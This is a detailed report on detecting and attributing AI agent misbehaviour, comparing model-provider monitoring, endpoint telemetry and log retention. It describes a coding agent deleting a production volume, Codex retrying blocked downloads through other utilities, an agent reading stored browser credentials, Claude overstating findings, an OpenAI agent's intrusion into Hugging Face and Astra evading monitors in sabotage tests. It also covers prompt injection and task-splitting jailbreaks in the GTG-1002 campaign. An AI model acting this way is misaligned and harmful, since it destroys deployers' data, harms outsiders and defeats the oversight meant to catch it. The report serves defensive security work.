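# Detecting and attributing misbehaviour by AI agents in customer environments

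## How an agent acts in a customer's systems, and who records what

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by acting on other systems as well as writing text. For example, a coding agent takes an instruction from a developer, reads the relevant files, runs commands, examines their output and continues until the model returns a final answer. Companies run agents on developers' laptops, on servers and inside cloud accounts, often with access to source code, customer data and passwords. When an agent deletes the wrong data or sends a file to a stranger, investigators need records to find out what happened, and those records are spread across several organisations.

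The *model provider* is the company that runs the model and answers the agent's calls to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *deployer* is the provider's customer, the organisation that runs the agent in its own systems. The *agent program*, which many engineers call a harness, sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are agent programs. The maker of the agent program need not be the model provider. For example, Cursor can run on an Anthropic model, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works, notes that users can point Codex at any server that offers the same interface.

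A *tool call* is a request by the model that the agent program do something, such as run a command or query a database. The model itself only produces text. Other software acts on that text and causes every effect on a file or server, usually with permissions that the deployer has granted. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent on a task, including all its model calls and tool calls.

### The path of one tool call

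In a hypothetical case, a developer at a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The project folder contains a script, `cleanup.sh`, that a colleague wrote to delete leftover test data. The same machine also has a file containing an operations token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it manage the company's cloud storage. By the end of the session, the test passes, but a storage volume the company needed is gone.

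The agent program begins by assembling a prompt. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder and the developer's message. The program sends the prompt to the provider, and the model returns either a final message or a tool call. A tool call for a shell command contains the tool's name, the command, the folder to run it in and an identifier for the call. In the invented case, the tool call is for `cleanup.sh`, and nothing on the company's machine has changed yet.

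The agent program can now refuse, ask the developer for approval, or trigger a *hook*, a point at which the program runs the deployer's own code, for instance to check a command before it starts. If the command goes through, the program starts a shell on the host (the machine that the agent runs on), the shell starts the script, and the script starts further programs, known as child processes. One reads the token from its file, and another sends a deletion request over the network to the cloud service, with the token attached.

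This kind of token is a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The cloud service checks the token and finds that it belongs to "ops-bot", a *service account*, which is an account for software rather than a person. This account is allowed to delete volumes, so the service deletes the volume and records the deletion under the name ops-bot.

The script prints "clean-up finished" and ends. The agent program adds this line to the next prompt, labelled with the identifier of the original call. Bolin explains that each new request from Codex repeats the whole conversation so far, beginning with an exact copy of the old prompt. The provider therefore receives the output of every tool call in the next request, but it doesn't learn what a tool did unless the tool printed it. Here the output doesn't mention a token or a volume, and the model then runs the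 test again and reports success.

In a real session, a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted summary. Some tools, such as the web search that OpenAI's interface supplies, do not start a process on the customer's machine. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the program's own shell tool, so third-party tools have to enforce their own limits.

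### Who holds which record

A different party holds the record of each part of this path. *Provider-side telemetry* is the provider's record of model inputs, outputs, times and accounts. *Host telemetry* is the machine's record of processes, file access and network connections. An *audit log* is a service's record of who did what to it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it cannot show |
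|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-side telemetry | Model provider | Prompts, returned tool output, the model's replies, times, session and account. In the example: the request to run `cleanup.sh` and the line "clean-up finished" | What the script did on the machine; the use of the token; the deletion |
| The agent program's own log | Deployer | Tool calls, approvals and printed results. In the example: much the same as the provider's record | What scripts and child processes did once they had started |
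| Host telemetry | Deployer, often through a security company | Processes, files and connections. In the example: the shell, the script, its child processes and the reading of the token file | The instruction that led to the command; what the remote service did |
| Cloud audit log | Cloud service, which gives the customer access | Which account did what to which resource, and when. In the example: a deletion by "ops-bot" | Which person, program or session used the token |
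| An outsider's own logs | Any outside service or person that the agent reaches | Incoming requests, with their network addresses and accounts. In the example: nothing, since the damage stayed inside the company | The model provider, the session and the deployer |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on the limits in the first and last rows. It assumes a provider that logs the input, output, time, session and account of each model call but observes nothing beyond its own interface, including tools, the machine and any software that rewrites content on its way to the model. An outside victim can see the harmful action but not the model calls behind it.

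The provider's record may also be gone by the time anyone asks for it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider by default stores no such content. According to Bolin, Codex repeats the full conversation in every request partly to support those customers. Their own copy of the conversation may be the only one, and it lacks the model's full reasoning in readable form, because Codex receives that reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block for the provider's server to decrypt.

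On the customer's side, the problem is that different tools record an agent's instructions and its actions. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "semantic gap" and describes an agent that starts tidying some code, reads a malicious instruction on a web page and inserts a backdoor. A monitor inside the agent program might record a successful call to execute a script, while a monitor on the machine would record a shell process writing to a file. Both entries would be accurate, but ordinary work would produce the same two entries.

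The agent program's log is also limited because it contains only the events that the program reports. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that newly written scripts, compiled programs and child processes can act without appearing in it. A short-lived helper process can start another program, detach it and exit within moments, which breaks the visible link to the agent. The tool described in the paper records processes and files from the operating system's kernel, the layer every program must go through to reach the disk, but the paper states that these records do not recover what the model was trying to do. An agent may also write a scheduled job that the operating system runs an hour later, after the agent has exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor that follows only the agent's own processes and their descendants will miss this job.

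Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a case that illustrates host telemetry in practice. Sophos sells *endpoint detection*, security software on a machine that raises alerts on suspicious host telemetry. On one customer's computer, Cursor used a script to write a second script into the Windows startup folder, a common way for malicious software to survive a restart. The security software blocked it. Sophos had the command line and the file name, which suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but its analysts could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents.

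### What counts as misbehaviour

Misbehaviour here means any action by an agent that goes beyond what the deployer asked for or allowed, and any action that harms outsiders, even if the deployer wanted it. The definition includes harm the deployer wanted because some deployers are malicious. Chocron and colleagues separate unintentional harm, where a well-meaning operator's agent spams strangers or overloads somebody's server, from intentional harm, where the agent's assigned task is fraud or intrusion. Our definition is a little wider than Ezell and colleagues' definition of an *incident*, which requires that the event directly or indirectly cause harm. Under ours, an agent that reads a password file it was not supposed to read has misbehaved even if no harm results.

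An alert does not prove that an agent misbehaved. Sophos analysed seven days of blocked AI agent activity on Windows machines in June 2026 and found that rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2 per cent of the rule hits, counted by machine. One frequent trigger was a browser automation add-on that decrypts stored browser credentials. Sophos judged the example it examined almost certainly benign, but still thought the rule should have fired.

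Other examples are harder to classify. Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official site with a Windows utility that intruders often misuse. After the security software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to another utility that intruders often misuse, and the software blocked that too. Sophos treats this as the routine persistence of a coding agent. The download was legitimate, but an agent that looks for a way around a block has arguably gone beyond what the deployer allowed.

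### Four causes that look alike

Nobody asked ops-bot to delete anything, so the deletion is misbehaviour however it is interpreted. The host telemetry and audit log would look much the same under four quite different explanations.

It may have been *the model's own choice*. In that case, the model requested a clean-up that the task did not require, perhaps without first opening the script, and no attacker need be involved. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a study of the risks of the open-source agent OpenClaw and its relatives, calls this harmful misoperation and traces it to vague goals and a partial view of the system. On its engineering blog in March 2026, Anthropic distinguished overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test resource, and both from a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. It wrote that it did not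 then see the last of these in practice. That statement predates the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which Chocron and colleagues cite as a recent example of a system whose effective objectives diverged from its assigned mission.

It may have been *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. An error message or a note in the project folder might have included an instruction for any agent to run `cleanup.sh` before the tests. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack by asking an agent to build a program whose documentation pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt presented a command as a necessary build step, and the agent ran it, sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. Evidence of an injection is in the text that the model read before the tool call, so an investigator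 who has only the host telemetry and the audit log will probably not find it.

It may have been *a malicious or stolen account*. An insider, or an intruder with the developer's login, could have explicitly told the agent to run the script, and the agent would have complied. Someone who had copied the token could even have deleted the volume without using the agent, and the audit log would still show "ops-bot".

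Finally, the fault may lie in *permissions or set-up*. The script may have pointed at live storage instead of test storage, or the token may have granted more permissions than anyone realised.

These categories overlap somewhat. Li and colleagues keep a separate class for malicious extensions, where an attacker gets harmful code or instructions into a plug-in that the agent loads, and this shares features with both an injection and a faulty set-up. More importantly, one incident can easily have two kinds of explanation, because faulty permissions explain why an action succeeded, while the other causes explain why someone or something attempted it.

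The data loss at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, shows this and is the closest real case to the invented one. In April 2026 a coding agent in Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, which relays the founder Jer Crane's account, the agent found a token in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, and he had not known that it also gave authority over everything else the company kept with its cloud host, Railway. The agent then deleted the production volume with one call, which also deleted the backups because Railway stored them on the same volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting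 autonomously* reported that some months of data could not be fully recovered, though Crane later said that the data had been recovered.

The incident required both the model's choice and the faulty permissions. Much of the press attention went to the agent's written "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking. The confession is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. Ezell and colleagues caution that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts does not always match how it arrived at the action.

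Parties with something at stake can disagree about the cause of the same event. In December 2025 an interruption hit Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported, according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, that Amazon's agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error (a misconfigured role), not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that the product involved, Kiro, asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

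These accounts are compatible. Amazon may well be right about why the action could succeed, but a person with the same role would still have had to choose to delete the environment. To determine whether the engineer or the model made that choice, an investigator would need the session's prompts, tool calls and approvals, because the permission settings don't record it.

People disagree about where to watch for such events. Some would rely on the model provider, which holds the conversation and can compare many customers. Others would monitor the customer's machines, where the commands run. Still others would give each agent its own credentials with limited permissions, so that the audit log names the agent instead of "ops-bot" and the token cannot delete a volume. Whichever a company prefers, it faces three disputed questions. The first is how to establish what an agent did and why, which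 requires matching records that different parties hold. The second is whose agent it was, which an outsider harmed by it usually cannot tell. Both are problems of *attribution*, the linking of an action to its source, but the source may be a session, a cause or a responsible operator, and evidence for one does not necessarily identify the others. The third is what to do first, because *containment* (stopping further harm by halting the agent, cutting its network access or revoking its credentials) competes for time with finding out what happened.

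## The case for monitoring by the model provider

Every tool call starts as text on the model provider's servers, so the provider has a view of an agent's work that nobody else has. It has the prompts and tool output, including any injected instructions, and the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's monitors can read this reasoning, while Codex customers get only a summary.

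Because the provider serves many customers and knows which account sent each request, it can check whether misbehaviour seen in one customer's session also appears in other accounts, which a single customer cannot do. It can also suspend an account without access to the customer's machines. Neither step needs the deployer's help, which matters because a customer who uses an agent to break into other people's systems is very unlikely to install software to detect it.

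OpenAI and Anthropic add that some misuse doesn't show in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden prompt hundreds of times until one version gets through. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) extends the argument to agents that go wrong without an attacker, such as one that carries on after being told to stop. To detect this, a monitor has to see both the instruction and what the agent did afterwards. The argument is sound, and it explains why the providers care so much about keeping logs.

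### From traffic classifiers to whole-session monitors

The simplest tool is a traffic classifier, a model that scores each prompt or response for a category such as cyberattack and can block it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that queries to Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, can also go to a different model, Opus 4.8, if they concern cyber security, biology or chemistry. Anthropic said this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions. Such a classifier may judge only a small piece of text, which is a weakness because a request to scan a network for open ports looks much the same whether it comes from a hired tester or an attacker.

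A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it produces each token (a word or part of one). It can recognise patterns that tend to accompany, say, an attempt to get round a safeguard. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. Only whoever runs the model can use one, because the activations normally stay on the server.

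OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that uses these instruments in stages. Probes run on every token. When one fires, automated investigators that use more computing power examine the tool calls, whatever reasoning is available and the order of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An investigator can detect that a deletion has nothing to do with what the user asked for an hour earlier. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. That is a large amount for monitoring, and it would presumably be far larger if the investigators read everything.

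OpenAI first required this system for its own training runs and tests. It extended monitoring to customers when it released its model Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a monitor for misaligned behaviour, based on the internal one, covers all external use of Astra with tools.

*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) gives second-hand figures for an earlier monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents. In five months, the monitor reportedly analysed tens of millions of sessions. It raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at a moderate level, many of them from deliberate red-teaming (staged attacks). A thousand alerts looks like a manageable number for people to review, but the count does not include misbehaviour the monitor missed.

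At the account level, the provider combines signals from many sessions. It can then ban accounts, as happened in the best-documented public case, or restrict what the model will do for them. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and counts roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group built a framework that split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate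 Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also posed as security firm employees doing defensive tests. They stepped in mainly to approve the larger steps, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group's activity ran to thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any human operator could have typed. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude themselves to analyse the data.

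The case supports the providers' argument well. The attackers were themselves the deployer, so monitoring on the deployer's side would have been useless. Each victim could have seen at most its own intruder, whereas Anthropic could connect the victims through the accounts that had attacked them. Claude carried out the small jobs one at a time despite its training, but Anthropic still detected the pattern across them.

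But detection came only after a handful of intrusions had succeeded, and the report gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long the group went unnoticed. Ten days is also a long time for a victim to have an intruder in its systems, although Anthropic was banning accounts throughout.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only Claude usage. Its logs don't include anything the group did with another company's model, or by hand with a stolen password. Anthropic also mentions evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams, which may not have used Claude.

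Claude's own statements were also poor evidence. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. An investigator who accepted Claude's reports without checking them would have counted too many break-ins.

### A second model that checks risky tool calls

An alert often arrives after the agent has made the tool call. *Auto-review*, which OpenAI added to Codex in April 2026, happens before the command runs. By default, the agent must ask a person for permission to do anything outside the Codex sandbox. With auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers the request instead.

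According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for customers, this reviewer typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact action that the agent proposes. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses the action, the agent receives the reviewer's explanation and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the turn. The provider supplies the reviewer, but deployers can replace parts of the policy it applies.

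Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. The paper illustrates ordinary use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and get no review. An automated reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After four refusals the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests, and would probably have stopped reading them long before the end.

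The reviewer did well on synthetic test cases but missed some. It refused 99.3 per cent of the prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The figure falls to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra cases it allowed weren't serious enough to refuse. It also refused 90.3 per cent of the cases of overeager behaviour, which involve no attacker and are the closest to the PocketOS deletion. Because the researchers constructed the cases, these figures are not rates for real incidents.

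In the invented case of `cleanup.sh`, suppose that the sandbox blocks the script's call to the cloud service and the agent asks for network access to run it again. The reviewer then sees a request to run a clean-up script in a session about a failing test. It could open the script and find the deletion, but according to OpenAI's documentation, it rarely makes such checks. If the deployer had already allowed network access, the agent would not have needed to ask, and the reviewer would never have seen the command. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intent could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. They want other monitors for these cases, including ones that read the model's reasoning.

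### How far reasoning monitors can be trusted

In OpenAI's tests for the Astra system card, monitors that could see a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to its actions and final answers. Each monitor was a second model that answered a question about what the first model had done during a task, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. Some monitors saw only the reasoning, some only the actions and final answers, and some saw everything. OpenAI scored them with g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

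In its August 2026 technical report on the previous month's Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face's systems. The claim is plausible because OpenAI's investigators later found much related behaviour by searching the models' reasoning, and the company had previously concentrated its reasoning monitors on internal coding, not on research workloads like this one.

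Still, OpenAI ran this test itself, after the fact and knowing what the attack looked like. The test can't show how staff would have handled the page among that week's other alerts. The agents were also running in OpenAI's research environment, so OpenAI was both provider and deployer and could stop the runs itself. The company similarly claims that auto-review, in preliminary experiments, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

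In September OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes less of it. Astra sometimes writes almost no reasoning, which leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes at length, but it remained in some tests. In those tests, OpenAI had planted something in the task that shifted Astra's answers, while the written reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of it.

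Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told several models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as by avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning before giving the right answer.

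When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. Monitors that could see its actions caught far more than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI also found that monitors limited to actions scored better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but in one test this was because Astra, though no less intent on hiding stolen figures, hid them more clumsily.

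OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions, and that it found no evidence of Astra concealing real reasoning inside innocent text. A harmful task that requires much reasoning should therefore still leave a trace in what the model writes. This helps less in customers' systems, where an agent can do a lot of damage with little reasoning, as at PocketOS. Nothing suggests that the agent there was hiding anything. But an investigator who wants to know why a model made such a call needs its reasoning, and Astra writes less of it.

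OpenAI also concedes that similar declines in future models would probably make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is investigating probes and other methods as alternatives. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. This lets the model do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about competitors, who might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

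The August claim therefore applies to the models OpenAI was running in July. Customers can't infer from it how well the same monitor would work on Astra or its successors.

### What never reaches the provider

A provider can see that an agent requested an action but may not be able to tell whether it happened. If the agent program refuses the call or the connection drops, the provider may see only an error message or a session that ends. This often doesn't matter for detection, since a request to delete a production volume deserves an alert whether or not the deletion succeeds. It matters much more afterwards, when someone has to establish what was lost.

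The provider also can't read what the agent program never sends, such as the operations token in the invented case. A probe of the model's activations would not have helped either, because the model had no information about the token. OpenAI recommends combining its own checks with sandboxing, monitoring and company policies on the customer's side. This is reasonable advice, but it implies that the provider's checks are not enough on their own.

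Self-hosted models are a harder problem. A company can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it on its own servers. The model's maker then receives no data about its use and has no account to suspend. Anthropic has partly addressed this by sharing information on GTG-1002 with industry partners. It also argued that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models. This may help others recognise the methods, but it doesn't create logs of what self-hosted models do, and an attacker who has read Anthropic's report has a good reason to switch to one.

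### How long the logs last, and who holds them

Retention of text that does reach the provider now depends on the model as well as the contract. The table gives the main terms as of November 2026, taken from OpenAI's data controls page for developers and Anthropic's *Covered Models* and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. "Covered models" are those Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, currently its Fable and Mythos models.

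| Arrangement | What remains after a request, and for how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface, default | Prompts, responses and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | No prompts or responses in the abuse-monitoring logs, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | OpenAI staff, for those images only |
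| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Content in storage that the customer controls; OpenAI gets the category and severity of an alert | The customer and automated systems |
| Anthropic, covered models, default | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Automated systems; a few approved reviewers, for instance after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Activity data, which the customer can keep in its own cloud account | Automated systems and the customer's staff |

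Both companies keep some data for longer when the law requires it or a safety matter is open. OpenAI also reserves the right to give a customer written notice and withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

Zero retention also doesn't cover all data. OpenAI's interfaces for agents and for stored conversations aren't eligible for it, and they keep their working data until the customer deletes it. If an agent sends data to a tool server that another company runs, that company's retention policy applies. An investigator may therefore find records that the customer didn't think existed.

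Access through a cloud reseller changes who holds the logs. According to Anthropic, when a customer uses a covered model through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud, and through Google Cloud's Agent Platform it stays in Google's. With Claude Platform on AWS, a different product with a similar name, Anthropic holds the data. Anthropic says its retention rule applies to the model on every platform, so the logs should exist somewhere. Anyone who needs them has to find out which platform the session used and ask the company that holds its logs.

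Many customers object to the model provider reading their data at all. Anthropic's 30-day rule, introduced in June 2026, overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, as Forrester pointed out. Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and that they must notify their own customers and change contracts whenever another party holds their data. Anthropic defended the rule by arguing that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that the use of stolen credentials is hard to detect without a record of a company's normal traffic.

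Both providers have since moved towards a compromise in which automated systems read the content but the provider's staff do not. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, with Anthropic's policy. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, planned for release in phases from autumn 2026. It offered eligible customers zero retention until then. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, since 30-day retention remains the default.

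The compromise works well for an honest company whose credentials have been stolen, because Anthropic's system alerts the company's own staff, who can tell whether the session was theirs. But it also helps a malicious customer, since the alert may go to the person whose activity triggered it. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by also receiving the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover customers who have zero retention during the transition.

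Both designs, however, limit the provider's ability to investigate across sessions. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic's investigators could examine the content of many sessions together. If the content belongs to separate customers and only they can open it, the provider's staff can compare little more than alert categories unless the customers agree to share. The same restriction would hinder an outsider who asks the provider to search its logs for a particular session.

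Customers can get some records of their own under these arrangements. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can both leave the content in the customer's storage, and Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their retained data. By default, Codex saves auto-review transcripts in a folder on the user's computer, where the deployer can analyse them later. But the agent was working on the same computer, and with broad enough permissions it could alter or delete the transcripts.

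## The case for monitoring on the customer's machines

An agent with broad permissions can alter its own transcript, but on a monitored machine other software also keeps records. The operating system starts every process and opens every file, so a sensor at that level records these events regardless of the agent program's logs or the model's later account. In the invented case, the provider's records contained no trace of the child process that opened the token file, but a sensor on the developer's machine would have recorded it.

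This argument for monitoring by the deployer holds no matter who runs the model. An open-weight model on the company's own servers sends nothing to a provider, but a sensor can still record the processes its commands start. The deployer also decides how long to keep the records. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's monitoring system, reports that the company keeps its agent telemetry for 13 months, compared with the usual 30 days at model providers. And the deployer has context that a provider lacks, such as which token gives access to the production system and whether its own security testers ran a port scan.

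A company can put its sensors in the operating system or in the agent program, and each position misses part of what the other records.

### How an endpoint rule fires

Every process has a parent, the process that started it, so a sensor can arrange the activity on a machine as a *process tree*. For each process, it typically stores the command line, the user account, the time, the files opened and the network connections. An endpoint detection rule is a pattern in these events. When the pattern appears, the software either blocks the action or silently records the match for analysts.

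In one of Sophos' examples, Claude Code was using a browser automation skill from GStack, a popular add-on pack for coding agents. A shell started the skill's own program, which started the JavaScript runtime Node.js, which in turn started PowerShell, a Windows command language. The PowerShell command took encrypted data from Node.js, had Windows decrypt it with the user's key and returned the result. Sophos has a rule, Creds_3b, for processes that decrypt browser credentials in this way, and it needs no information about Claude Code or what the user had asked for.

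In the invented case, the company could write its own rule to fire when any process descended from a coding agent opens the file containing the operations token. If the rule blocked the read, the volume would survive. But the rule would also fire when the developer opened the file from a terminal window inside Cursor, since that terminal also descends from the editor.

### Coding agents that set off rules for intruders

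Sophos sells the endpoint product that supplied its week of data from June 2026. The shares are of machines, so an agent that triggers one rule 50 times on a single laptop counts once.

| Type of behaviour | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Running code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Running programs with a low reputation score | 4.1% | under 10% |
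| Evading defences | under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Contact with outside servers in the manner of an intruder | under 4.1% | 34.0% |

The rule Creds_3b accounted for 42.6 per cent of the blocking hits for credential access, and Creds_6a for 36.2 per cent. The Creds_6a hits that Sophos examined involved Python. In one case, Claude shut down a series of browser processes and then ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also ran a Windows command that lists saved logins. The user had started Claude with a setting that skips its permission prompts. Sophos had called the GStack case benign but didn't say the same of this one, and wrote that the listing command alone would be enough to bring in an analyst.

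Some rules fire because of the agent's coding style. Sophos wrote one such rule more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell that used particular text formatting to disguise itself. Coding agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, so Sophos has adjusted the rule to fire on them less often.

The study is good evidence of how agents resemble intruders, but not of how often they do. Sophos doesn't report how many machines it observed, how many ran agents without any hits, or how many hits turned out to be harmful. It describes the work as a short first look and says the shift in customers' telemetry is not large yet.

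### Why agent, developer and intruder look alike

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* points out that an agent's commands run under the developer's account, inside processes the developer launched. Agents also use the developer's ordinary tools. Installing a package, for instance, downloads code over an encrypted connection and runs it in a shell, whether a person or an agent asked for it. An agent that tries a second download tool after the first fails, as Codex did, does what an intruder at a keyboard would do.

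*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) formalises this resemblance in a short proof. It describes the visible footprint of a program *p* as a pair, *x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))*, where *β* is behaviour, such as the shape of the process tree and the timing of connections, and *ι* is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β(a) = β(b)* but *ι(a) ≠ ι(b)*. A detector *f* that uses only *β* must give the same result for both, so *f(a) = f(b)*. If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

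Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads, running each five times on one Windows workstation. One behavioural rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that held an outgoing encrypted connection and had a shell among its descendant processes. A broader rule dropped the interpreter condition. Both rules flagged every twin. Their own open-source detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known provider of language models, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

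Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the bench is too small to rank products, and that a better behavioural rule might use finer signals, such as the delay between a model's response and the next command. Their detector takes a snapshot every hour, so it can miss activity in between. An agent that worked intermittently appeared in about one snapshot in three.

The twin problem mostly affects companies looking for agents that nobody approved. With an approved agent, the process tree usually contains a recognisable program such as `claude.exe`, which is how Sophos linked its hits to agents. But the tree is the same whether the agent is following its user, an injected instruction or an intruder who has taken over the developer's account.

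A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources might reveal AI systems beyond human control, called it "futile" to separate agents from people by their technical traces. The engineer advised treating agents as human actors and monitoring them with the methods already used against human attackers. This is sensible for raising alerts, because somebody should look at a process that dumps saved passwords, whoever started it. But it doesn't help an investigator find the cause, for which the company needs a record of the session.

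### Hooks and Elastic's collector

A hook can supply such a record as the agent works. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs hooks when a session starts and ends, when the user submits a prompt, and before and after nearly every tool call. Each time, it passes structured data to the deployer's script. Anthropic's sample of the data passed before a tool call contains the session identifier, the location of the conversation file, the current folder, the permission mode, and the tool's name and arguments. The script can record this data and can also return a decision. In Cursor, a hook that runs before a shell command can allow the command, deny it or ask the user.

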